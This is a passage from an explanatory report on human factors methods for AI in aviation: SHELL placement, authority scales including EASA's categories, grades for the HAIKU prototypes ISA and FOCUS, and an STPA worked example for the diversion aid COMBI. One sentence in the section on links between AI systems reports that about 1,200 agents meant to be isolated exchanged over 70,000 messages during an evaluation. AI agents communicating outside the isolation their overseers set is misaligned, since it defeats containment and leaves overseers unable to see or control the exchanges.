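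In a much larger experiment using a language model, *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned participants to work with another person or with an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The final sample was 2,234 people, of whom 1,258 had an AI partner. Participants had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could in a shared workspace. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate images. Every ten seconds, the software prompted it to either act or do nothing. It could do everything its human partner could except submit the finished work. Ju and Aral didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI until afterwards.

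| Measure | People with an AI partner, compared with people with a human partner |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per worker | 50% more |
| Text quality, as other people rated it on a seven-point scale | 0.32 points higher |
| Image quality, on the same scale | 0.14 points lower |
| Variety of the text | Lower |
| Messages sent | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X. Advertisements from each kind of team performed about equally well overall.

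The 50% figure is per worker. A human pair has two workers, so on these numbers it still made about a third more advertisements than one person with the agent. The experiment also had no group of people working alone, so it can't show whether the gain came from having a partner at all or would have been just as large with a program that people used as an ordinary tool.

The messages people sent their partners are more relevant to the dispute. Human pairs who chatted more about personal and social things were more productive. People who did the same with an AI partner produced less and worse work, whereas messages about the task went with better work. This somewhat favours Shneiderman, because it suggests that people do better when they don't treat the agent as they would a colleague. But Ju and Aral randomised the partner, not the style of conversation, so weaker participants may simply have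 chatted more.

Two other experiments examined the effect of believing that a teammate is an AI system. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a person secretly played the AI system, so differences between the groups should come mainly from what the participants believed. The study compared 10 all-human teams with 12 teams that had the supposed AI system. The belief affected team performance, and participants at first rated the "AI" teammate lower than a human one. By the third session the difference in ratings was negligible, and trust had risen with each session. With only 22 teams, the study could easily have missed a small difference. The person may also have behaved differently while pretending to be a machine.

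*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups played cooperation games with one member labelled as either an AI system or a human. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the label did not. Players in groups with an AI-labelled member felt slightly less pressure to conform, but gave similar ratings for fairness and trust. They saw the AI system as part of the team but also as more of a tool than a teammate, so they apparently found "tool" and "teammate" less opposed than people who write about the subject do.

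Combining such results requires checking what "team" meant in each study. In their audit, Shi and colleagues found 27 papers that studied one person with one AI system, and 14 of these used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their outcomes. In one paper they discuss, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In another, doctors and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Only the second study can show how clinicians coordinate with one another around an AI system. Shi and colleagues picked their papers for variety, so their counts don't describe the whole field. Their coders also often disagreed at first about which arrangement a paper had studied (one pair agreed on 9 of 16).

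There is so far no good experimental evidence that calling an AI system a teammate improves how people work with it. The system's abilities and how people divide the work with it appear to matter more than the name.

### Giving it a component of its own

If an AI system fits none of SHELL's blocks, an analyst could add a new one. The reasons for doing so are mostly practical. A separate block would cover details that the others leave out, such as what data the developers used, which version is running, when they last retrained the system and what explanations it can produce. The analyst would also not have to treat a neural network as a kind of checklist.

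It is hard to decide what to connect to the new block. If the block follows SHELL's rule that every link has a person at one end, the analyst still can't record a bad value passing from a sensor to the AI system. If it doesn't, the model has to include links between machines. Someone also has to decide which systems belong in the block, since a broad definition of AI would include even the ground proximity warning. Analysts could also blame the "AI" block and look no further, as happened with "pilot error" when the real problem was a display or a training course.

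Researchers who have extended related frameworks for AI have kept it with other technology. In *Human factors in the age of AI*, Vatn and Myklebust (2026) use the human-technology-organisation framework, which describes work through the interactions among those three components. "Technology" includes the procedures for using a machine, which SHELL puts in a block of their own. Vatn and Myklebust add regulation as a fourth component but keep the AI system under technology.

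They reason that law now shapes how organisations develop and use AI systems. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In SHELL, an analyst would have to put such a law under software, because it is a rule, or under environment, because it is an outside pressure. Vatn and Myklebust also argue that, because developers keep retraining these systems, an organisation can't treat development as finished before use begins, and has to work out how developers and users will keep working together. It also needs people and processes, as well as technical tools, to explain the system's decisions to anyone who asks. An analyst using SHELL could easily overlook these needs, since the developers may never meet the operator. However, the article is a short theoretical introduction, and Vatn and Myklebust don't apply the framework to an actual accident or workplace.

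*An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (Xu and Gao, 2024) extends sociotechnical systems theory. That theory began with Trist and Bamforth's study of British coal mines, where powered machinery had changed how miners worked together as well as how they cut coal. It holds that an organisation should design its social and technical sides together, because improving one at the expense of the other makes the whole work worse. Xu and Gao keep AI on the technical side but describe it as a potential collaborator as well as a tool. In their framework, people lead the collaboration and keep final authority over decisions.

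This approach tries to accommodate both sides of the dispute, and it may well be the sensible one. An analyst can say that a program shares in a decision without suggesting that it shares in the responsibility. Xu and Gao also want analysts to look at four levels: the person with the AI system, the organisation, the "ecosystem" of connected systems across organisations, and society. For example, a runway-sequencing aid that works well in one tower might keep sending traffic to a neighbouring airport faster than the aid there can handle it, and neither tower's SHELL diagram would show the problem. Xu and Gao say that their nine design principles still need validation. Working through four levels could also take an analyst a great deal of time before they find anything that an operator or a manager can change.

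### Describing what the joint system does

The remaining option is to ignore what each part is made of. In the 1980s, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed treating a person and a machine that work on the same task as one "joint cognitive system" and describing it by how it keeps a situation under control. STAMP, a model of how accidents happen, also treats both people and machines as controllers. Under this option, it matters much less whether the AI system counts as software or as a colleague.

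Schrills and Franke give this idea a definite structure. Their example is an industrial oven. A technician reads the thermometer, compares the reading with a target and turns a dial, and an automatic controller does exactly the same. Each runs a loop with an input, a reference (the goal, and the methods for judging how far away it is) and an output. When a person and an AI system share a task they share the loop, and Schrills and Franke say that three things have to be right:

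- Input adequacy: the person and the machine have, between them, enough correct information for the task. Users of COVID-19 contact apps tried to make up for a lack of it when they considered whether they had worn masks or been indoors, which the apps' risk scores commonly left out.
- Reference consonance: the goals and methods of one don't contradict those of the other. They needn't be identical. A program that rewards short, punitive replies on a forum will work against a manager who wants to encourage newcomers.
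- Output operativity: each enables the other to do something useful next. A household energy system that reports a high electricity tariff is accurate, but one that suggests running the dishwasher at 22:00 to save €0.34 gives the user something to do.

An analyst can apply these tests without deciding where the AI system belongs in the model. The tests can also reveal faults that don't lie in any single part. In the forum example, the program does what its developers trained it to do and the manager does their job, so inspecting either one alone would reveal nothing wrong.

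Neogi and colleagues give another reason to look at what the whole system does. They cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. An analyst going through the SHELL blocks would record a missing procedure, while one who followed the joint system would record what the pilots did without one, and could then ask whether pilots could still do this with a new AI system in place.

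Schrills and Franke call their model a design aid that nobody has yet validated. They don't know whether the three qualities are independent, how to measure them reliably, or whether they predict behaviour better than existing measures. They also acknowledge that the model becomes less clear when there are several people and several AI systems, as there normally are in a control tower.

The joint description also blurs who did what. In a theoretical paper, *Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2025) distinguish systems in which people and AI agents stay separate and coordinate from "Centaurian" systems, in which they merge into a single decision-making unit. If a doctor and a program reach a diagnosis as one unit, only the joint description is accurate. But a court or licensing body will still want to know what the doctor decided, so the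 analyst will have to separate the doctor's part from the program's.

### Choosing by the purpose of the analysis

None of the five is correct for every purpose. A workable rule is to find out who will act on the analysis and what they are able to change, then put the AI system where the diagram shows that thing. Someone who can only alter a display needs to see the links, for instance, and has little use for a diagram of four levels of society. For the runway-sequencing aid, the rule gives a different placement for each kind of reader:

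| Who will act on the analysis | What they can change | Where to put the aid |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer approving the aid for use | Its design and its documents | With the hardware and software |
| A display designer | What the controller sees and can enter | On the links |
| A trainer of tower staff | Who tells whom what, including the aid | Beside the people, with a named person responsible for it |
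| The organisation that runs the tower, or its regulator | Retraining, contracts with developers, rules | In a component of its own, or in a framework that includes organisation and regulation |
| A manager deciding how to divide the work | Which tasks the controller and the aid each do | Nowhere in particular; describe the joint system |

Suppose the aid puts a light aircraft close behind a heavy jet, whose wake can roll a small aircraft over, and the controller objects only just in time. The tower has asked for an analysis because it is about to order new displays, so the analyst draws the aid on the link between the controller and the traffic. The analyst finds that the screen shows the order of the aircraft but not the gap the aid has assumed between them, which the designer can add.

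The same drawing would have been a poor guide if the tower had been deciding whether to keep letting the aid's order stand unless someone objects. For that decision, the analyst would do better to study the controller and the aid as one system during a busy hour and see how often the controller has time to object. Since both placements of the aid are defensible, the analyst should note on the diagram which one they chose and why. Otherwise, a colleague comparing several incidents may count the same fault as an equipment problem in one and a teamwork problem in another.

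## Grading how much the AI system decides

The analyst also has to grade the AI system's level of authority, which is how far it may decide and act without a person's approval. A note on the diagram of where the system belongs does not record this. The ground proximity warning system and MCAS both belong with the hardware and software, but the warning system leaves the flying to the pilots, while MCAS moved the stabiliser without a command from them. There are three main scales for grading authority, and a system's grade can differ quite a lot between them.

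### Ten levels for one decision

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised the best-known scale in 1978, for undersea vehicles that people controlled remotely. Kirwan lists its ten levels in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person takes every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
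| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out that option if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto the option, then carries it out |
| 7 | Carries it out automatically, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Carries it out, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Carries it out, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
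| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The scale measures different things at different levels. From level 2 to level 4, the person sees fewer options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in how the person gives consent, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what the person finds out afterwards. For an operator, the step from 5 to 6 may matter most, because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. If a controller is too busy with a radio call to respond, a proposed change doesn't happen at level 5 but does at level 6.

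The scale is also hard to apply to systems that supply information without proposing anything. Weather radar gives pilots no options to choose from, so it can't be at level 2, but level 1 would be wrong too, since the radar does help them.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this in 2000 by grading four stages of a task separately. They took the stages from a simple model of how people process information, which EASA summarises in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (March 2024). A storm ahead of an aircraft illustrates them:

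- Acquiring information: a sensor picks up the storm.
- Analysing it: a program predicts where the storm will be in ten minutes.
- Deciding: the pilot or a program chooses to pass north of it.
- Acting: the pilot or the autopilot turns the aircraft.

A machine may perform any of these functions to a low or high degree, so the analyst gives it a profile of scores instead of one number. An autopilot that holds an altitude scores high on acting but low on deciding, because the pilot chose the altitude. A program that only suggests diagnoses scores high on analysis and low on acting.

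Analysts still have to judge where one stage ends and the next begins. If they classify a shortlist of airports, such as COMBI's, only as analysis, they will understate how much the program decides.

### EASA's categories from 1A to 3B

EASA started from the same four stages but arranged them on a single line. It borrowed a distinction from HARVIS, an earlier research project, between automation that supports a person in a stage and automation that carries out the stage itself. It then graded the automatic functions by how closely a person oversees them.

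| Category | What the AI system does | The end user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports acquiring and analysing information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the choice between options | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction; the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions and actions in relative independence; the user supervises and can still intervene | Partial |
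| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the user can override it when safety or security requires | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

In EASA's classification, a program that predicts how fast an aircraft will climb would be 1A, and a program that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or correct is 1B. A system reaches 2A when it starts to decide or act automatically, although the operator, whom EASA calls the "end user", can still override everything it does. EASA's example of 3A is one person who supervises a fleet of drones and ends a drone's flight after an alert.

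Levels 2A and 2B differ in whose goal the work serves and who divides it up. In cooperation (2A), the AI system helps users reach their own goal, follows a division of tasks that its designers fixed beforehand, and reports what it has done. In collaboration (2B), the user and the system pursue a shared goal and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they go. They therefore have to communicate and need a common picture of what is going on, which EASA calls shared situation awareness. EASA acknowledges that an AI system has no awareness, only a representation of the situation. In one of its examples of collaboration, the AI system manages speed during a descent, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone.

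EASA grades only systems that contain a machine-learning model, so MCAS would have no category, despite how much it could affect the aircraft. The developer grades the system's main tasks, not every small function. If several categories apply, the system gets the highest one, which stays the same throughout the flight. When in doubt, the developer should assume the higher level.

### Where EASA's rules stand

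Issue 02 is guidance that developers don't yet have to follow. EASA took its first step towards binding rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and models trained with or without labelled examples. The consultation was due to last three months. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for specific fields such as air operations and air traffic management.

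That second proposal had not appeared by 10 September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that day that the comment period for the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The work may well continue for some time, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places it in a phase lasting from 2024 to 2027.

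On 3 June 2026 EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds Level 3, for operations in which the user is at a distance or absent. It also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly written knowledge.

In a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in Kuala Lumpur in September, EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "proposed". The paper lists four levels instead of three, adding a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or feeding into a decision. A developer who grades a system now should record which issue the grade comes from, because a background program that counts as 1A today could move down to Level 0.

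### Grading ISA and FOCUS

The runway-sequencing aid in the earlier examples is the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype from HAIKU, a European research project on AI in aviation. FOCUS, the startle-recovery aid for a pilot flying alone, comes from the same project.

ISA works at airports with a single runway. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one aircraft is due to land, a second to take off and a third to land. If the third flies faster than expected, the gap for the take-off becomes too small. ISA then moves the third aircraft ahead of the departure and renumbers the electronic strips, the entries on the controller's screen that each stand for one aircraft. The controller can ask why.

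Two accounts differ on what happens next. In 2024, Kirwan and colleagues described ISA as making suggestions, which the controller either followed or rejected by starting a new sequence. A year later, Kirwan wrote that ISA implements its change if the controller does nothing for a short time. Neither account describes ISA speaking to the aircraft, so presumably the controller still has to clear each one to land or take off.

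FOCUS responds to startle, which disrupts a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. It detects startle using extreme gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. FOCUS highlights a display, such as vertical speed, and moves on to the next once the pilot has looked at it. If the pilot finds the next display unaided, FOCUS doesn't highlight it. The pilot can cancel FOCUS once back in control.

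| Scale | ISA | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 6 for the order on the strips; 4 for clearing aircraft | 7 for highlighting a display; 4 at most for flying the aircraft |
| Acquiring information | High | High |
| Analysing information | High | High |
| Deciding | Fairly high, subject to a veto | Low |
| Acting | Low; changes the strips | Low; changes the display |
| EASA | 2A | 1A, or 1B in case of doubt |

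Kirwan assigned the 2A grade, and the other entries come from applying the scales to his descriptions. Each system gets two numbers on the ten-level scale because the number depends on which decision is being graded. FOCUS chooses a display to highlight without human approval, which is level 7, but for flying the aircraft it only suggests where to look.

Under EASA's guidance, FOCUS falls close to the boundary between Levels 1A and 1B. Highlighting a display augments the information the pilot sees, which fits 1A. But FOCUS selects the display based on an emergency procedure, so it also hints at what to do next, and a cautious developer would choose 1B. Its automatic highlighting doesn't raise it to Level 2. EASA writes in one passage that the user carries out all the actions at Level 1, but in its detailed guidance it allows some automatic action at that level and treats it as irrelevant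 to the grade.

A system in a low category can still have considerable influence. Someone who can't think clearly for 20 seconds may follow a highlight without questioning it, and FOCUS could then affect the flight more than ISA affects a calm controller with time to spare. EASA's September paper partly allows for this, because EASA wants assurance effort to match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

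### Whether ISA belongs at 2A

Kirwan grades ISA as 2A because it gives the controller advice and then implements the change if the controller does not act in time. If it only gave advice, it would be 1B. He also thinks AI may stop being just more automation at the step from 2A to 2B, so it is worth checking that ISA belongs in 2A.

Much of EASA's text supports him. One of its examples of 2A is a system that decides whether to continue a landing at decision height, where the crew must climb away unless they can see the runway or its lights. If the system continues, the pilot can still go around. A system can therefore be 2A even if it goes ahead unless someone objects. The division of work between ISA and the controller is also fixed. ISA proposes an order, and the controller accepts or rejects it.

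The 2A grade is less secure under EASA's definition of authority, which is the ability of one team member to make decisions without the other's approval. When the time runs out, the order changes without the controller's approval, so ISA appears to hold some authority. Yet at 2A the user is supposed to have full authority, and a system that takes over part of it belongs at 2B. ISA also fits Kirwan's own paraphrase of 2A rather badly. He describes a 2A agent as one that completes tasks on the operator's demand, but ISA resequences the traffic when an aircraft speeds up, whether or not the controller has asked.

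The answer depends on whether "full authority" means a right to object or a real chance to do so. Suppose the controller has 30 seconds to veto a change and spends 40 seconds talking to a pilot who has just broken off a landing. The controller still had the right to object, but no chance to use it. A controller who isn't busy may also miss a change. Kirwan and colleagues report that some participants in an early trial didn't notice the arrows that mark a new order on the strips. They don't say how many or connect this with the veto, but controllers can't object to a change they haven't seen.

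On balance, 2A is the better grade, because 2B also requires a shared picture of the situation and the ability to reassign tasks in real time, and neither account suggests that ISA has these. The grade is safe only if trials show that controllers can check every change in the time available. Without that evidence, the developer would have to lean towards 2B under EASA's rule for doubtful cases, even though some of EASA's expectations for 2B, such as two-way communication, have little to do with what ISA does.

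Even a correct grade leaves out a lot. EASA also puts an assistant that sets up an aircraft for its approach after the pilot has made the decision at 2A. On the ten-level scale, that assistant would be at 5, while ISA is at 6. The grade also omits how long the veto lasts and what happens if the order is wrong. EASA deals with the consequences of failure through a separate scale of assurance levels. For now, it won't accept models trained on labelled examples in airborne equipment at the two most critical levels, A and B.

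Graders may also weigh the criteria differently. Kirwan grades COMBI, a diversion aid that leaves the choice of airport to the crew, as 2A/2B because the crew can negotiate with it. Under EASA's text, however, a system that only offers options would be 1B. An analyst comparing systems by category should check the reasons for each grade before assuming that two systems graded 2A are alike.

### The objection that authority is not a fixed sum

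On both the ten-level scale and EASA's, the person has less control whenever the machine has more. In EASA's table, the user's authority goes from full to partial to limited as the AI system's share grows. EASA also rules that at any moment a task belongs to either the user or the AI system, never both. Critics of such scales object that the machine can gain control without the person losing any.

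Shneiderman, who wants designers to treat AI as a tool, puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a design can score high on both. In his example, a phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture and may have more control over the result than with a manual camera. ISA might do something similar for controllers. Kirwan expects it to look further ahead than they can now, which would give them more time to arrange the traffic as they want.

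People and machines can also both lose control at the same time. On Lion Air 610, MCAS was acting on a false reading, and the pilots didn't know about MCAS. On a scale that only shows authority passing from the pilots to the machine, MCAS would appear to have gained whatever control the pilots lost.

Another criticism is that classifying by level assumes the work stays the same whoever does it. This assumption is older than the levels. Paul Fitts drew up a well-known list of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people, and designers have often given machines whatever they could manage and left people the rest. Kirwan calls this the left-over principle, and warns that it will return with AI unless someone updates the list. But automation also creates work. A controller with ISA no longer has to calculate every order, but does have to check proposals within a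 time limit, and a rating of 6 or 2A doesn't show how hard that is.

The defence of levels is mostly practical. EASA describes its categories as a common reference for all fields of aviation, which helps to determine how much a developer has to demonstrate. A regulator has to set those requirements before the system enters service, when nobody can yet study how people work with it. The categories also mark where legal questions change. EASA considers the existing rules on accountability unaffected at Levels 1 and 2, but expects to need to reconsider them at Level 3, where the AI system has full authority.

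The ten-level scale also helps designers. Changing an aid from "wait for approval" to "go ahead unless vetoed" moves it from level 5 to level 6, and someone has to justify that move, even though the change could take a programmer a few minutes and pass for a minor setting.

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for both permission to act and influence over the result. For a single action, permission is close to a fixed sum, because either the controller has to approve the new order or the system may proceed without approval. A good display can increase the controller's influence without changing the permissions, so influence is not a fixed sum. Levels record permission fairly well, which a regulator needs, but they are a poor guide to how well the controller and ISA will handle a busy hour. To judge that, the analyst has to watch them work.

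### Letting authority shift during the task

An operator's need for help can change within seconds, and some researchers propose that authority should change with it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes two ways to do this. With adaptable automation, a person turns the automation on or changes its level during the operation. With adaptive automation, the level changes automatically, according to the time, the person's performance or state, or another measure the designers chose.

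ISA would be adaptable if the controller could switch it from vetoes to approvals when traffic was light. Kirwan describes FOCUS as, in effect, adaptive automation, because it begins directing the pilot's attention when it detects startle. FOCUS changes its guidance and not who controls the aircraft, but the same principle could apply to a system that took over the controls.

Adaptive automation is attractive because people who are overloaded or startled may be unable to ask for help. But they may also fail to notice that the automation has changed what it is doing. On Asiana 214, three pilots missed the autothrottle's change to HOLD mode, even though they used the autothrottle on every flight. Adaptable automation avoids such surprises, but it gives a busy person one more decision to make. It therefore seems best suited to changes that people can see coming, such as the start of rush hour,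 rather than sudden events such as a lightning strike, when there is no time for that decision.

Kirwan raises two further difficulties. First, designers have to plan how the work returns to the person, who needs enough practice to remain able to do it. Second, a system that judges a pilot's state has to measure it, for example by heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity. Pilots need to be medically fit to keep their licences, so they may worry about what the recordings reveal and who else will see them.

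EASA's framework already allows tasks to shift somewhat at 2B. It separates the allocation scheme, which lists every task the AI system may take on, from the allocation pattern, which lists the tasks it has at the moment. In EASA's example, a system that manages altitude handles only speed during the cruise but also handles flaps, ailerons and thrust during the initial climb. The scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B, but the pattern follows a plan at 2A and can change freely within the scheme at 2B.

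The fixed scheme limits what a shifting system can do, but it may still leave engineers with a lot to test. If a scheme contains ten tasks and either the pilot or the system can hold each one, there are 2^10, or 1,024, possible patterns. Designers can rule out many of them, and most of the rest may be harmless. But the pilot has to know which pattern applies at any moment, and an accident investigator has to know which one applied at the time. Neither can tell from the category, because a 2B system that has handed every task back to the pilot is still a 2B system. EASA wants AI systems to record data for investigators, and for a 2B system those data would have to include whether the pilot or the system held each task, and when that changed.

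## Finding hazards in the links around the AI system

A record of who held each task helps after an accident, but an analyst can also look for mismatches beforehand by asking, for each of the AI system's links, what the system needs from the other side and what happens if it gets something else. The table applies these questions to six links. The mismatches are invented examples that use the three HAIKU prototypes: ISA, which orders traffic on a runway; FOCUS, which helps a startled pilot; and COMBI, which proposes diversion airports.

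| Link | Question to ask | Typical mismatch | Is a person in the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and operator | Can the operator tell what the system is doing, and take over if it stops? | FOCUS stops highlighting displays, and the pilot can't tell whether it has finished or failed | Yes |
| AI and procedures | Does the system work from the same rules as the people around it? | An airline revises its lightning-strike procedure, but FOCUS still follows the old one | No |
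| AI and sensors | What does the system do with a reading that is wrong, late or missing? | A wrong speed reading leads ISA to leave too small a gap for a take-off | No |
| AI and environment | Which conditions are missing from the training data? | ISA predicts landing times in snow after training at an airport that has none | No |
| AI and AI | What does each system take from the other, and would anything catch an error in it? | Another program forecasts a storm in the wrong place, and COMBI ranks airports by that forecast | No |
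| Person and person, through the AI | Do both people get the same information from the system? | The captain has read COMBI's reasons for an airport, but the first officer has seen only its name | Yes, at both ends |

An analyst using SHELL would examine the link between the operator and the machine whether or not the machine uses AI. For an AI system, *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* adds questions that don't arise with a lever, such as whether advice arrives early enough for the person to weigh it, and whether the person would know enough to take over if the system suddenly handed back control. Over-reliance and unclear authority to decide are also mismatches on this link. Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)*, would address unclear authority by clarifying policy.

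A hazard can arise on the link with procedures when the system lags behind the manual, as FOCUS does in the table, or when the manual lags behind the system. Kirwan thinks standard procedures may become more fluid as AI systems keep finding new ways to optimise an operation. Crews could then be working in a way that nobody has written down.

Ordinary software has already caused problems in its links with sensors and the environment. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements didn't include it. The program treated the signals as a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. In a less serious case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved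 with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them and the ferry operator needed tow trucks to remove them.

In both cases, someone could have compared a written rule with the conditions it would meet. This comparison is harder with a learned model, because its limits depend on its training data. ISA's developers used a database of tens of thousands of landings at Alicante, in varied conditions. This should help ISA at Alicante, but the size of the database doesn't indicate how well ISA would work elsewhere. Even at Alicante, its predictions could gradually become less accurate if the traffic changed. Ziakkas and colleagues call this algorithmic drift and recommend continuous validation.

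Links between AI systems may become common. Kirwan expects chains in which one AI system passes its output to another before a person sees it, and warns that problems could spread across safety barriers that designers meant to be separate. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during an evaluation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A diagram that showed each agent separately, with only its task and operator, would have had no link for those messages.

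When an AI system comes between two people, an analyst can easily misidentify the cause of a problem, because SHELL links people directly to each other and has no place for a system between them. If a captain and first officer disagree about an airport because they have seen different screens, the analyst may record poor communication and recommend teamwork training, when the remedy is to show both pilots the same screen.

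SHELL leaves out four of the six links because they have no person in them. An analyst could draw a second diagram with the AI system in the centre, which would raise the right questions but still treat each link separately. The wrong storm forecast in the table passes from one program to another and then to two pilots, so the analyst needs a method that traces it through every step.

### How STAMP and STPA work

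Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) partly for accidents in which every component works as its designers specified. In older methods, analysts divide a system into components, estimate how each might fail and combine the results. Those methods wouldn't have helped the ferry operator, since the anti-theft devices worked as designed. STAMP treats safety as a control problem, meaning that something has to keep the behaviour of the whole system within safe limits.

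A controller is a person, program or organisation that acts on a process to achieve a goal. It has a process model, which is its picture of the current state of things, and a way of choosing what to do. It issues control actions, such as a command to brake, and receives feedback that updates the process model. A person's process model is usually called a mental model.

Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 accident in Moscow in which the process models of the pilots and the software were both wrong. A Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the system would not deploy the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

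STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method, based on STAMP, for finding such problems in advance. It has four steps:

1. State the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are conditions of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances.
2. Draw the control structure, with each controller, its control actions and its feedback.
3. Identify the control actions that could be unsafe, and when.
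4. Work out why each might happen, or why a safe action might not be carried out.

A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller doesn't provide it when the situation calls for it.
- The controller provides it when it is dangerous.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long, which applies only to actions that last for some time.

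Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. The analyst must still supply the context, because the same braking command is correct after landing but dangerous during take-off. The analyst also considers only the worst case in STPA. If an automatic brake could fail to act after landing, the analyst lists this even though the pilots can brake by hand.

The handbook claims that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. However, Leveson and Thomas are promoting their own method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations instead of setting out the comparisons. Kirwan is more even-handed. He considers STPA systematic but also values HAZOP, an older method from the chemical industry in which a group looks for ways an operation could deviate from its design. He calls HAZOP less structured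 but comparatively agile.

### Applying STPA to COMBI

COMBI is a good test because it doesn't operate the aircraft's controls. When a crew can use neither the destination nor the alternate (the planned back-up airport), COMBI reduces the search for another airport from 12–15 minutes to less than one. It uses data on all European airports, the weather, the aircraft, its fuel and altitude, and the passengers. The crew can change COMBI's priorities, ask about its choices or ignore it.

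Members of the HAIKU team began an STPA of this assistant. In *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance*, dos Reis, Villani and colleagues (2024) treated the pilots and the assistant as one system, so that they could vary the roles of both instead of designing the assistant around a fixed idea of the pilot. They had drawn a control structure but had not completed the detailed analysis, so the worked example below is an illustration based on public descriptions of COMBI, not the team's own result.

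Step 1 is to identify the losses and hazards. The losses are death or injury, damage to the aircraft, and passengers stranded far from their destination. The two main hazards are that the aircraft commits to an airport where it can't land safely, or that it no longer has enough fuel to reach a usable one. In STPA, "COMBI gives bad advice" is a possible cause involving one component, not a hazard. Defining hazards by the aircraft's situation lets analysts also consider causes that have nothing to do with COMBI.

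The second step is to map the control structure. Air traffic controllers instruct the crew, the crew direct the aircraft's automation, and the automation moves the aircraft. Feedback passes in the opposite direction. COMBI is outside this chain. It receives priorities from the crew and returns a shortlist of airports. Strictly, the shortlist is feedback, because COMBI has no authority over the pilots. But COMBI also filters out airports, so it is useful to analyse the shortlist as a control action. According to Leveson and Thomas, confusing feedback with control actions usually makes little difference, since the same problem will come up in a later step.

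An analyst can find a possible hazard even in this simple drawing. Suppose a passenger becomes seriously ill and the crew need an airport near a large hospital. They can change COMBI's priorities, but the analyst has to find out whether those priorities include hospitals. If they don't, the crew have no way of telling COMBI that they need one nearby.

**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** The analyst goes through the four ways for COMBI and then for the crew, who are controllers too.

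| Way of being unsafe | COMBI proposes a shortlist | The crew choose an airport |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No list appears when the destination and the alternate have both closed | The crew make no choice while fuel runs down |
| Provided when dangerous | The list includes a runway too short for the aircraft's present weight | The crew choose an airport where a storm is now arriving |
| Wrong time or order | The list appears before COMBI has received the latest weather report | The crew turn towards an airport before checking that it can accept them |
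| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The list stays on the display after one of its airports has closed | Doesn't apply, because the choice is a single act |

**Step 4: reasons.** The analyst then looks for causes of each entry. For the short runway, there are at least three:

- COMBI's process model could be wrong because the airport has closed part of the runway and nobody has updated the database.
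- Feedback could be missing. If the aircraft has a brake fault that COMBI receives no data about, COMBI may list a runway that would normally be long enough.
- The learned model could weigh the factors badly. If runway length seldom decided the matter in its training examples, it may give too much weight to convenient connections for passengers.

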